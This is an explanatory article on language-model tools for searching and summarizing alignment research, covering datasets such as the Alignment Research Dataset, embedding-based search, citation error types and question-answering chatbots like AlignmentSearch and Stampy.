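# Language models as tools for navigating and summarizing alignment research

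## The alignment literature and the tools that read it

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend and to detect when they do not. Researchers publish quickly and in many places, and some now use language models to do part of their reading. Language models are AI systems trained to predict text, and they can answer questions, summarize and write. A newcomer may ask a chatbot about the field, and a team compiling a yearly review may use a model to sort thousands of links. How far these readers can rely on the results depends on the state of the literature, how the tools work and which kinds of error matter to them.

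### Where alignment research appears

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) divides the field into forward and backward alignment. In forward alignment, researchers train a system to behave in line with human intentions and values, for example by having it learn from people's feedback. In backward alignment, they gather evidence on whether a system is aligned and work out how to govern it. The subjects range from human feedback to the internal workings of neural networks to government policy. According to the survey, a shared goal unites these directions, whereas a shared methodology unites most fields. This makes alignment papers harder to search for, because they lack the technical vocabulary that a common method would give them.

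Many papers go first to arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post their work without waiting for peer review. A growing number also reach the large machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis on the web forum LessWrong, covers the 55,794 papers that three of these conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model sorted them by title and abstract and placed 2,328 under AI safety, a category somewhat wider than alignment. The number of safety papers per year rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS.

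The conferences give a lopsided picture of the field, however. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, accounts for 657 of the papers. Control, the study of how to keep an AI system safe even if it works against its overseers, accounts for 9, and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the misbehaviour, account for 5. The compilers warn that their count leaves out preprints, workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

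Much of this other writing is on two linked websites. LessWrong hosts discussion of AI and of reasoning in general, and in 2018 its team launched the Alignment Forum for established alignment researchers. By 2021, several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments to the Alignment Forum, according to its FAQ *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* Only some 50 to 100 members could post without review, and they could also promote other people's posts from LessWrong. The founders preferred a forum to a journal because it allows immediate publication and lets readers rate quality, and they hoped it would become "the archive and library of the field". The software copies every new Alignment Forum post and comment to LessWrong, according to the Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*, so a program that collects pages from both sites will pick up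 the same text twice.

AI companies publish on their own sites. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, for instance, has published experiments on training methods, an open-source tool for auditing models, and the findings of a joint evaluation with OpenAI. Newsletters and personal lists of links direct readers to all these places.

There is no agreed figure for the size of the alignment literature. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, reports about 45,000 articles on AI safety between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. The conference analysis finds only 215 accepted safety papers for 2019 to 2023, partly because it covers just three conferences and partly because the two counts define the subject very differently. ETO uses a broad definition, applies it with a model that sometimes produces false positives,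 and calls its numbers estimates. It also omits articles published only in Chinese, which may be a considerable gap, since ETO's *AI safety* page puts China second only to the United States in English-language articles on the subject, with 6,772 against 11,829 between 2019 and 2024.

### Why the field is hard to search

According to Kirchner and colleagues, who collected and analyzed alignment writing for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), researchers share ideas across different media to exchange them faster, which makes the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter.

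The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the third in a yearly series, gives some idea of how many places a thorough reader has to look. Its sources, listed in *Methodology*, include every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 researchers. They also include every Alignment Forum post, every LessWrong post under the heading "AI", four people's lists of links, a year of Twitter, and the pages of several conferences and workshops. The search left out private documents and the chat servers where researchers talk informally. The compilers also acknowledge that they mostly captured work on problems that already lend themselves to a paper, and tended to miss early, half-formed ideas.

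"Steerability" is on the list because some academics use it where others write "alignment", so a search for only one of the words would miss papers that use the other. "Alignment" also has an unrelated technical meaning, the lining up of sequences, and the compilers had to remove papers on sequence indexing from their results. Librarians measure these two problems as recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant papers that a search finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant. If 100 relevant papers exist and a search returns 50 papers, 40 of them relevant, its recall is 40% and its precision 80%. Precision is easy to estimate because a person can check the 50 results. Recall is harder because it requires knowing about the 60 relevant papers that the search missed.

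Even a good list of search words would not be enough to identify the alignment literature, because researchers can mean different things by the same word. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a structured review of 172 papers on value alignment, describes the papers' definitions as diverse and often shallow, and notes that some papers give none.

Following familiar names is less useful than it once was. In the conference analysis, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 had a verified tie to a known safety organization or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of such ties, too few to change the trend. Most of the growth comes from people outside the dedicated community, whom a newcomer would miss by searching only for well-known safety groups.

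Guides written by people go out of date. The Alignment Forum's 2021 page recommends four series of posts to beginners. One reader who followed that advice in late 2021 later commented that the first series was a confusing introduction and that nothing had shown them what else was worth reading, though they called this "just one data point". Another comment pointed out that the list contained nothing on interpretability, by then a large part of the field.

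### What readers ask the tools to do

A reader can use a language model to find works, summarize them and explain them. Many products do all three in one reply, but each task fails in different ways and needs its own test.

A reader looking for papers asks the tool a question and gets a list. They can check each paper listed, but they cannot see which ones the tool missed. A reader who asks for a summary of one or more texts can compare it with the originals, but doing so requires the reading that the summary was supposed to save. An explanation should help the reader understand an idea and use it. It can fail to do this even if every sentence is accurate, and comparing it with the source text will not reveal the failure.

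### How the tools work

Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts each next word, or piece of a word, more accurately. To write an answer, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text so far and predicts again. If a person asks about a paper and the model cannot search, it can draw only on what it learned in training, and it may produce a plausible title for a paper that does not exist.

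Search tools therefore put a corpus beside the model, that is, a collection of documents gathered and formatted for software. To search a corpus by meaning, many of them use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that stands for the meaning of a passage, so that similar passages lie close together. Software commonly measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between two lists *u* and *v*:

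cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

A cosine similarity near 1 means that two embeddings point in nearly the same direction, and a value near 0 means that they have little in common. For example, with embeddings of only three numbers, the question "how do I stop a chatbot from flattering people?" might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), a passage on sycophancy, the field's usual term for such flattery, (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), and a passage on aligning DNA sequences (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The question scores 0.99 against the sycophancy passage and 0.27 against the DNA passage. The question and the sycophancy passage can match this closely without sharing any important words, so comparing embeddings helps in a field whose terms vary, provided that the corpus contains the right document.

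Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) combines search with text generation. The software splits the corpus into passages and stores an embedding for each. When a user asks a question, the software computes the question's embedding, finds the closest passages, perhaps ten, and gives them to the model with the question and an instruction to answer from those passages. The reader gets an answer with sources they can open.

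Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces errors but does not eliminate them. In the commentary *New sources of inaccuracy?* (2025), Shao points out that the model still writes by predicting likely words after retrieving sources, and that those sources may conflict or be wrong. Shao's example is a Google search summary from February 2025 that drew on a real web page, an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers, and presented it as fact. Shao offers a conceptual framework and no new measurements, so the commentary explains why errors persist but not how often they occur.

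A research agent is a language model that runs searches, reads the results and searches again before it writes a report. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a system in which some agents do this reading for others. Four "librarian" agents first build a shared survey of earlier methods for fixing a given fault in a model. Five other agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each consults the survey and a table of results so far, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice before testing it. If the survey omitted an important method, each of the five would miss it unless its own searches found it.

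### The errors that tests count

Researchers who test these tools count several kinds of error, and a hypothetical paper helps to distinguish them. Suppose Ilves and Okonjo published "Detecting Flattery in Two Small Chat Models" at a workshop in 2024. Their detector caught four in five flattering answers to single questions in English, but they did not test it on longer conversations, other languages or larger models.

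| Error | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Missed work | A relevant work exists, and the tool does not return it | A reader asks for research on sycophancy and receives twelve papers. Ilves and Okonjo, who wrote only of "flattery", are not among them |
| Fabricated reference | A citation to a work that does not exist | The tool cites "Flattery at Scale" by Ilves and Okonjo, who never wrote such a paper |
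| Altered reference | A citation to a real work with a wrong title, authors, venue or link | The tool gives the right title and names the authors as Ilves and Tanaka |
| Misattributed citation | A citation to a real work that does not say what it is cited for | The tool cites the paper, with every detail correct, for the claim that larger models flatter more |
| Overgeneralization | A statement of a finding that is broader than the study supports, often because it drops the conditions | "Detectors catch four in five flattering answers" |

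A fabricated reference is fairly easy to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing. A misattributed citation passes that check, and only someone who opens the paper will notice it. Overgeneralization is harder still to spot, because the statement is close to the truth and the missing conditions may be in a methods section that few people read. When a tool misses a relevant work, nothing in the answer shows the omission.

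If a citation has a garbled title and two wrong authors, one auditor may classify it as altered and another as fabricated, so error rates from different studies may not be comparable. Human authors make all of these errors too, so a tool's error rate is more informative when compared with the rate for people doing the same job.

### Research debt and distillation

Chris Olah and Shan Carter's 2017 essay *Research Debt* introduced the term "research debt" for the effort a newcomer must spend because a field's ideas were never well explained or digested. They name four forms, which LessWrong's *Distillation and Pedagogy* page quotes in full: poor exposition, undigested ideas, bad abstractions and notation, and the noise of too many papers competing for attention. A writer explains an idea once, but every reader must work to understand it, so a bad explanation wastes more effort as the audience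 grows. The remedy is distillation, which means rewriting existing research to make it easier to understand, often with better concepts or notation. Olah and Carter hold that distillation can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery, a claim that bears on whether a language model's summary counts as distillation.

### The kinds of evidence

Six kinds of evidence bear on how well the tools do these jobs.

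Developers' reports on their own tools show how the tools work and what experienced users can do with them, but the developers choose the examples.

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they let researchers compare several tools on equal terms. They work best for questions whose answers experts already agree on.

In controlled summary tests, researchers have models summarize chosen texts under set conditions and compare the summaries with the originals. These tests can show how often models overgeneralize and which instructions make the problem better or worse.

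Audits of reference lists check each citation against databases, and sometimes against the cited work itself. They can count fabricated references, altered references and misattributed citations, but they are little help in finding relevant works that the list omits.

The most direct evidence of how well a tool explains research comes from experiments in which readers are given different materials and then tested on what they have learned. But results from a short session with volunteers may be weak evidence about a researcher who uses a tool for months.

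Studies of whole literatures compare large numbers of papers, often across the years when the tools spread. They can detect homogenization, where people's topics, wording or framings become more alike because they use the same tools, but other changes over the same years make the cause hard to establish.

Much of the best evidence about these tools comes from studies of scientific literature in general. Tests on journal articles show how a tool handles abstracts, stable terms and complete databases, but alignment writing often has none of these.

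## Collections of alignment writing built for machines to search

A search tool can return only the documents in its corpus, so the choice of documents limits its recall. Compilers start from lists they already know, follow citations or copy the websites they read. Each method introduces selection bias because it picks up some kinds of work more readily than others.

### The Alignment Research Dataset

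Researchers had compiled bibliographies of alignment work before 2022, but these left out some sources, fell out of date or came in formats that software could not easily read. To replace them, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, built the Alignment Research Dataset. (*Researching Alignment Research* is another title for the same paper.) It held about 6,000 items that they counted as alignment writing:

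| Source | Items |
|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts | 2,138 |
| Articles from 14 blogs and websites | 1,326 |
| arXiv papers | 707 |
| Wiki entries | 582 |
| Transcripts of talks and interviews | 494 |
| Summaries from the *Alignment Newsletter* | 420 |
| Papers and reports not on arXiv | 372 |
| Books | 23 |

For comparison they added some 28,000 LessWrong posts, 1,679 AI papers that the alignment papers cite, and 1,000 papers on quantum physics.

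Kirchner and colleagues chose the blogs they considered relevant and included every article from each. As a result, 278 of the articles come from Qualia Computing, a blog mostly about consciousness, and only 10 from the blog of DeepMind's safety researchers. For the arXiv papers, they started from a bibliography compiled by Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel. People could browse the same bibliography in an app called *AI Safety Papers*, though the app's newest data dated from December 2020. Kirchner and colleagues added papers from two other bibliographies, papers that the *Alignment Newsletter* had covered, and papers they found themselves.

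They measured the field's growth on the Alignment Forum and arXiv only, since these were the largest sources and had a consistent format. The combined number of articles rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022. Some of that rise may reflect a change of venue, because the Alignment Forum opened only in 2018. Most researchers had written fewer than five articles, while a few had written more than 60.

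### Sorting the articles into subfields

Kirchner and colleagues wanted to see whether software could divide the field into subfields without human labels. They turned each article's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers using SPECTER, a model from the Allen Institute for AI trained on citations between papers. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first two to five paragraphs instead.

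They then grouped the embeddings with a method called *k*-means. A person chooses the number of groups, *k*, and the software places *k* centers among the articles. It assigns each article to the nearest center, moves each center to the average of its articles, and repeats these two steps until the groups settle. In doing so it tries to make this sum small:

S = Σⱼ Σₓ |*x* − *m*ⱼ|²

Here *x* is the embedding of an article in group *j*, and *m*ⱼ is the average of that group. Adding groups lets the sum shrink further, so we can't choose the number of groups by minimizing the sum. Kirchner and colleagues plotted the sum for different values of *k* and chose five, a choice they acknowledge is partly subjective.

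To name the groups, the researchers looked at who had written the most articles in each, then checked the names against the most common words.

| Subfield | Articles | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Formal and conceptual groundwork |
| Value alignment | 670 | Learning what people prefer and keeping AI systems from acting against it |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models |
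| Agent alignment | 567 | Systems that act in an environment, usually after training by trial and reward |
| AI governance | 383 | The politics, economics and ethics of the transition to advanced AI |

Theoretical work appeared mostly on the Alignment Forum and applied work mostly on arXiv, so a tool that searches only one of them will miss much of a subfield. But part of the separation could come from style, because abstracts and the openings of forum posts are written differently. Kirchner and colleagues also warn that articles in one group do not necessarily share a method or research agenda.

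They expected such a map to become outdated quickly. Interpretability has no group of its own among the five, but it is the largest category in the conference analysis that runs to 2026.

### Finding the papers the dataset had missed

The number of arXiv papers in the dataset fell sharply after 2019, while the number of forum posts kept rising. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers, and they trained a classifier to look for them. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Theirs used logistic regression, which multiplies each number in a paper's embedding *x* by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

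score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that papers of the wanted kind score high. The researchers used the 707 alignment papers as the wanted kind and the 1,679 papers that those papers cite as the other kind. They trained the classifier on 80% of the two sets and tested it on the rest.

The classifier reached an AUC of 0.75 on the test papers. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen alignment paper scores higher than a randomly chosen paper of the other kind. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1, so the classifier put about one pair in four in the wrong order. It did better on quantum physics papers, which it reliably rejected. The test against cited papers may understate its ability, since the compilers could have overlooked some alignment papers among them.

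Kirchner and colleagues then scored every paper in arXiv's main AI section and added those above 0.75. They chose this cutoff, which is unrelated to the AUC of 0.75, after looking at the scores of Alignment Forum posts and inspecting individual papers. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times as many as they had compiled by hand, and the apparent decline after 2019 disappeared.

They do not report the precision of this larger set, and it could be low even if the classifier mislabels only a small share of papers. Suppose a section of 50,000 papers contains 2,000 on alignment, and a classifier accepts half of those and 5% of the rest. It would add 1,000 alignment papers and 2,400 others, so its precision would be 29%. A count of the field's growth that includes such a set depends heavily on the classifier's errors.

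### The volunteers' version

Volunteers at AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site about AI safety, now maintain the dataset under the project name StampyAI, and chatbots use it as their corpus. According to its card on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset* is "a work in progress". It includes arXiv papers, whole blogs, YouTube channels, recommended readings from an AI safety course, and individual documents that the volunteers chose. It includes only selected posts from LessWrong and from the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

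An October 2024 version of the *AI Alignment Research Dataset* card gives a count of 14,271 entries, far fewer than the number of LessWrong posts alone in 2022. Each entry contains the full text, title, authors, date and web address. Entries for forum posts also include the votes and number of comments, but not the comments themselves.

According to the card, LessWrong posts give too much weight to "doom and existential risk", and people should be cautious about using the data to train models. The same imbalance affects search, because the passages closest to a general question about AI risk are more likely to come from LessWrong authors than their share of the whole field would suggest.

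The Hugging Face copy of StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* is also out of date, so anyone who downloads it will miss recent research. In August 2024, the newest change in its file history was about nine months old. In a 2026 LessWrong discussion, a maintainer confirmed that the copy was out of date and recommended the project's code instead, which also needed work. The maintainer described themself as the main bottleneck.

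### A database of papers that Claude read

In 2026 a LessWrong user called Corm, a former quantitative trader who had spent about a month learning about AI safety, described a different approach in *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*. Corm had found no good way to search for papers that used a given technique or released a given kind of data. The database took four steps:

1. Corm asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find as many AI safety papers as it could, along with existing lists of them. This produced about 350 papers, which served as seeds.
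2. Corm collected every paper that cited at least three of the seeds, about 8,000 in all.
3. Claude picked out the papers that it confidently judged to be about AI safety, roughly 3,000, and read them.
4. For each paper Claude wrote a summary, added tags and recorded details such as the authors and year. It also scored novelty, applicability and computing needs, though Corm advises readers not to put much stock in the scores.

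The database now holds close to 4,000 papers. The seeds and the 3,000 later papers account for about 3,350 of them. Corm does not explain the difference, although readers can submit papers. Corm thinks most of the papers are not substantive.

The entries are short enough that an AI system working on a particular problem can read all of them and decide which papers to open, whereas ordinary retrieval-augmented generation gives the model only the few closest passages. Corm reports finding the database helpful when planning a new project, and used it to choose datasets for one, but does not compare it with other ways of searching.

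The citation rule makes the result depend strongly on the seeds. Suppose two topics have 400 papers each, and that 40 papers on the first topic are seeds but only 4 on the second. A new paper on either topic cites 20 of its topic's papers, chosen at random. If *p* is the share of the topic's papers that are seeds, the chance that the new paper cites at least three of them is approximately:

P = 1 − [(1 − *p*)²⁰ + 20*p*(1 − *p*)¹⁹ + 190*p*²(1 − *p*)¹⁸]

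For the first topic, *p* is 0.1 and the chance is 32%, while for the second, *p* is 0.01 and the chance is 0.1%. A topic with a tenth of the seeds would get about one three-hundredth of the new papers. Real authors do not cite at random, and some papers cite across topics, so the actual gap could be much smaller or larger. But requiring three citations will usually magnify an imbalance in the seeds.

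The rule also favors recent work, because a paper from 2020 cannot cite a seed from 2023. Corm expects the database to be missing papers from 2020 and 2021 in particular.

Blog posts are unlikely to meet the rule because Corm followed citations among arXiv papers, and most posts are not on arXiv and have no formal reference list. The first search found a couple of posts, which Corm considered clearly too few. Claude's search also missed the Alignment Research Dataset, even though it was a public collection with a paper describing it.

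Readers soon found other gaps. One asked about *Distill*, an online machine-learning journal, and the Transformer Circuits site, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. Corm had nothing from *Distill* and was missing two Transformer Circuits papers. The reader added that the web versions of these papers include many results that the arXiv versions leave out, so a database can list a paper and still lack some of its findings. The Alignment Research Dataset covers both sites, and Corm began using the dataset's code to gather more blog posts. Corm later finished a first version of a separate section for forum posts.

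### Indexes of forums, podcasts and the wider web

*I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong* describes a LessWrong user's search engine, which covers about 372,000 documents. About 290,000 are LessWrong comments, 36,220 are full posts and 6,329 are short posts. The other 40,289 are articles from 173 Substack newsletters. The builder excluded LessWrong items with less than 5 karma, a score based on readers' votes.

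The software splits each document into passages of about 360 tokens (words or pieces of words), computes an embedding for each passage and averages these into one embedding per document. A user enters the address of a LessWrong or Substack page and gets the 100 documents with the highest cosine similarity to that page. The public version does not accept written questions, because the builder found that too expensive and complicated to offer widely.

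Averaging saves storage and time, but it can make part of a long post harder to find. In the earlier example with three-number embeddings, suppose half of a post is about sycophancy and has the embedding (0.8, 0.2, 0.3), and the other half is about aligning DNA sequences and has the embedding (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). Their average is (0.45, 0.55, 0.25). The question about flattery matched the sycophancy passage at 0.99, but it matches the averaged post at only 0.74. A shorter post that deals loosely with flattery throughout could easily rank above it.

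Scry is far larger, and the one person who built it did not design it only for alignment. Users connect it to an AI assistant, which writes database queries for them. By 7 September 2026 the index held 500 terabytes of uncompressed data, according to *Show EA programmatic internet research* (2026), including the full text of 90 million academic papers, a large citation catalog, most of Reddit, billions of video transcripts, and most technology forums and blogs. Some social media archives are open only to vetted clients.

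Queries can combine embeddings by arithmetic. In *Announcing Scry*, the builder's example concerns FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse affected the effective altruism movement. To find writing about the FTX crisis that has no guilty tone but may still mention guilt, the software computes a new embedding:

*v* = FTX − (guilty tone − topic of guilt)

The bracketed term is meant to isolate the tone from the subject, and subtracting it moves the search away from texts that sound guilty. An alignment researcher might use the same method to search for non-dismissive criticism of a proposal. The builder gives no measurements of how well the subtraction works.

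Scry's builder also argues, in the funding request *SOTA public research database search tool*, that an exhaustive search can provide negative evidence. Searching every document and finding nothing may be more valuable than getting a list of matches. That would help a researcher check whether anyone has already tried an idea. However, an empty result shows only that no document in the index matched the query. Earlier work might use different words or appear only in a private document.

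The assistant that writes the queries can also make mistakes. When an EA Forum user asked how well the forum represents the wider movement, Scry's builder used Scry to find out. The answer was that 99% of tagged posts, weighted by karma, were about AI. The user pointed out that of the four highest-rated posts, two were about FTX, one about earning money to give away and one about health. The builder agreed that the answer was wrong and blamed the language model rather than the data.

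Much discussion of alignment takes place in podcasts, which ordinary text search cannot reach. *What's actually inside 1,259 hours of AI safety podcasts*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, describes an index that divides 392 episodes into 75,534 searchable moments averaging about a minute each. The index covers eight shows and channels, including AXRP, which specializes in alignment research, and the general interview programs of Dwarkesh Patel and Lex Fridman. The search matches by meaning and takes the listener to the relevant point in the recording. An earlier version, *PodSearch*, covered 174 hours.

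The builder also used the index to draw conclusions about the field, and these are weaker. Under one heading, the builder claims that deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so it can pursue other goals later, "dominates the conversation". The evidence is a search that returned eight relevant moments from four podcasts, with no comparable counts for most other topics. Even a proper count would describe these eight sources, not the field, because the choice of shows determines who speaks.

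In the follow-up post *I indexed 1,259 hours of AI safety podcasts*, the builder checked how well the index covered two prominent researchers who disagree about alignment. It held eight appearances by Paul Christiano and three by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it lacked at least two well-known Yudkowsky interviews. A search about their disagreement could therefore present one side more fully than the other. The builder, who is not an alignment researcher, asked readers which episodes to add, because episodes were easy to add but it was hard to know which ones mattered.

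### How the collections compare

| Collection | What it includes | Who decides | How fresh it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Dataset | Papers, blogs, selected forum posts, videos | Volunteers, building on the 2022 compilers' choices | Hosted copy out of date |
| Claude-read database | Mostly arXiv papers since 2020, with a later section for posts | Claude's first search, the citation rule and Claude's judgment of relevance | Additions by submission, no stated schedule |
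| LessWrong search engine | LessWrong posts and comments, Substack articles | One builder, plus readers' votes | Nothing after 19 April at the time of the announcement |
| Scry | Papers, forums, company sites, social media and much else | One builder | Varies by source, and users must query the tool to find out |
| Podcast index | Eight shows and channels | One builder, with suggestions from readers | Builder adds episodes by hand-picked appearance or show |

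Scry is the most likely to contain a given document because it is the broadest collection, but it doesn't mark which documents are alignment research. Each user, or the assistant writing the query, has to decide that each time. The compilers of the smaller collections have already decided, which makes the results easier to use but limits every answer to what they included. Even Scry, the largest index, reflects one person's interests, since its builder set out to include "basically every interesting source I've been able to think of" (*Show LW*).

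Votes are another filter. A karma minimum removes a lot of noise from LessWrong, but it also removes posts that few people read or many people disliked. A newcomer might need to read an unpopular objection to a popular research agenda, but the filter would exclude it.

Nearly everything known about these collections comes from the people who built them. None of them reports a recall figure, and outside checks have mostly consisted of readers pointing out gaps or errors in the comments. A simple and more systematic check would be to take a reading list that the builders had not used, such as the links collected for the *Shallow Review*, and count how many of its items each collection contains. The result would depend on the list, but using the same list for every collection would allow a comparison between them.

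None of these collections can include private documents or conversations on closed chat servers unless someone publishes them. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that published alignment documents also offer little insight into the step-by-step process of research. A tool with a perfect copy of the published literature could therefore still fail to warn a researcher about an approach that other teams had tried and abandoned without publishing.

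## Chatbots and agents that answer questions from the alignment literature

A search returns a list of documents that the reader must still open and read. Since 2022, several groups have tried to build software that writes an answer from the matching passages. Most were volunteers or students working quickly, so the evidence on these tools is largely launch posts, readers' comments and one set of notes on how people used a chatbot.

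### What researchers asked for

In March 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a program where participants work on safety projects in small groups, published *A survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* to learn which tools would help researchers most. The same team built the Alignment Research Dataset. Twenty-two people answered the survey, according to *Results for a survey of tool use and workflows in alignment research* by team member Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2022). About half of them shared their research mainly on the Alignment Forum.

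Most respondents spent the majority of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming, although those who ran experiments spent by far the most time coding. Many of their frustrations were with the literature. There were too many papers and posts to read, the relevant ones were hard to find, and understanding them took a long time. One respondent wanted to know whether someone had already had the same idea "with different names for everything", and wished for someone who could sit down and explain other people's writing.

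The team also asked respondents whether each of several possible tools, assuming it worked, would make them more productive. Many strongly agreed that they would benefit from an AI version of their favorite alignment researcher that could comment on drafts. They also saw value in summaries of alignment research, but were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum with posts written by a language model. Their own suggestions included better search, a chatbot for asking questions about a particular paper, and an overview of what people had done and who was working on what. In separate interviews, researchers asked for a chatbot that cites papers for its answers.

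One respondent doubted that tools for understanding a large literature would speed up alignment much, and thought the harder task might be understanding half-formed ideas from a few people who know what they are doing. A search tool helps little with that, because the difficulty starts after the reader has found the text.

Twenty-two volunteers, half of them from one forum, cannot represent a field whose growth now comes mostly from outside the dedicated community. Thibodeau also used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to extract the key points from the written answers, so the list of frustrations may leave out some that the model missed. Direct quotes from respondents are more reliable evidence, and several describe trouble finding and understanding other people's work.

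### A $5,000 prize for an alignment chatbot

The survey was for people who already worked on alignment or hoped to. In *Speed running everyone through the bad alignment bingo* (2023), the LessWrong user ArthurB offered $5,000 for the best chatbot built by the end of March 2023 for people who had only just heard of the subject. The "bingo" is an imaginary card of common misconceptions that newcomers repeat.

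ArthurB planned to index LessWrong, the Alignment Forum, the explanatory site Arbital and perhaps some papers and books, and connect them to the model behind ChatGPT. The model would write search queries, compose an answer reflecting "the content and opinion of the data", and reply with endless patience. ArthurB also expected to need special prompts to stop ChatGPT from playing down the risks of AI.

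ArthurB therefore wanted the chatbot to persuade as well as inform. Any chatbot built to these instructions passes on the views in the documents its builders index. A newcomer who took it for a neutral guide could mistake opinions common on LessWrong for those of the whole field.

Commenters disagreed about whether a chatbot was the right tool. One preferred a list of carefully written answers and expected it to remain much more valuable than even a fairly good chatbot. Another wanted as few education projects as possible, all using the same language, and hoped ArthurB would work with an existing one.

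They also disagreed about the method. OpenAI released GPT-4 during the contest, and one commenter suggested skipping the search and pasting whole documents into its prompt. The prompt could hold about 8,000 tokens, almost enough for most of "List of Lethalities", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on why he expects advanced AI to be fatal. A commenter who tried a commercial service with three documents and a search step found it worked poorly. The commenter thought that three documents were too few and that newcomers needed an argument they could follow, not a summary of search results.

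One reader linked to an imitation of Yudkowsky on Character.ai, a service for chatting with simulated characters. It resembled the AI version of a favorite researcher that survey respondents had wanted, but the service appeared to create characters from very short descriptions. An update that month also left the characters unable to follow a conversation until the company reversed it. ArthurB argued that a search-based chatbot might give an irrelevant answer but would be less likely to contradict the prevailing views on LessWrong.

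The user laserfiche won the prize. ArthurB called that entry the best and the only one, although builders had linked to four projects in the same discussion. On 13 April, the slide presentation *AI Safety + Alignment Q&A Chatbot* (2023) listed five demonstrations by different builders. The chatbot was meant to avoid invented facts, cite sources, match its language to the user's level and allow follow-up questions. Several builders offered to pool their work with Stampy, a volunteer project already answering questions about AI safety.

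### AlignmentSearch

Three students at McGill University in Montreal built AlignmentSearch for the contest. They used the Alignment Research Dataset, whose contents ended in June 2022, and removed LessWrong posts with negative karma. They kept posts on subjects other than AI because these sometimes proved useful, for example when a user described a cognitive bias and wanted its name.

The students judged their tool's answers far better than those of ChatGPT alone, and at least as good as those of GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing search, which used stronger models. This was their own impression, and they published no scores.

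A user who tried it for a few minutes asked why people think AI is an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The answer mentioned a self-improving AI that might turn humans into paper clips, then moved on to the general need for safety research. It linked to sources but left out the reasoning. The paper clips come from a thought experiment about a system that pursues a harmless-sounding goal without limit, and a newcomer who did not know this would have learned little from the answer.

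The students agreed that the tool sometimes had trouble with basic questions. They saw fewer such errors in a version, not yet online, that searched the full dataset. Users later got an error message because the site's access key for OpenAI's model had stopped working, and a reply under the launch post pointed them to Stampy's chatbot instead.

### Stampy

Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, started Stampy as a program on the chat service Discord. It grew into AISafety.info, whose volunteers write and edit answers to common questions. In *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, the volunteers promised to give a chatbot specializing in alignment a more prominent place.

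AISafety.info's volunteers launched a prototype in December 2023 and described it in *AI Safety Chatbot*. It drew on the students' work and on an updated Alignment Research Dataset, which the volunteers had trimmed to improve its quality. Users could choose among three levels of difficulty, which used the same passages but gave the model different instructions. Pointing at a technical term brought up a human-written definition, and each answer ended with suggested questions that people had already answered. The volunteers warned that the chatbot might still give inaccurate or inappropriate answers.

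The volunteers expected automatic updates to supply the chatbot with new research. But one reader reported that it lacked information about some websites in a directory of AI safety projects, and asked whether the chatbot was up to date.

*Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, an unsigned review by someone working on the project, provides rare evidence of how people used such a tool. The reviewer watched all the available screen recordings of the chatbot from early June to early August 2024. Many came from developers testing the site, and many other visits lasted only moments. Some visitors chose a suggested question and seemed to read the answer, but fewer asked a second question.

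The recordings also showed several faults:

- Some questions produced an error message, and one got no reply within several minutes.
- Some replies began "Based on the sources provided" although there were no sources. The reviewer traced this to a bug that put the user's newest question into the summary of the earlier conversation.
- Some references gave every author's name twice.
- In one reply the model went on to write a question of its own, as if the user had asked it.
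- A visitor who typed a question that the volunteers had already answered got a machine-written answer, because only clicking on the listed question brought up the human one.

A few people from outside the field asked serious questions, including how to move into safety work, and the reviewer found all the answers satisfactory. That is one insider's opinion, and the notes do not describe any check of the answers against their sources. The recordings are better evidence of how people behaved. Most visitors were casual and so unlikely to open the cited papers and notice an error.

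The chatbot later gained a way to avoid the last fault on the list. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, the chatbot gives a human-written answer when one exists and generates its own only when it finds no match. In March 2026 the page still warned that the chatbot would sometimes make things up.

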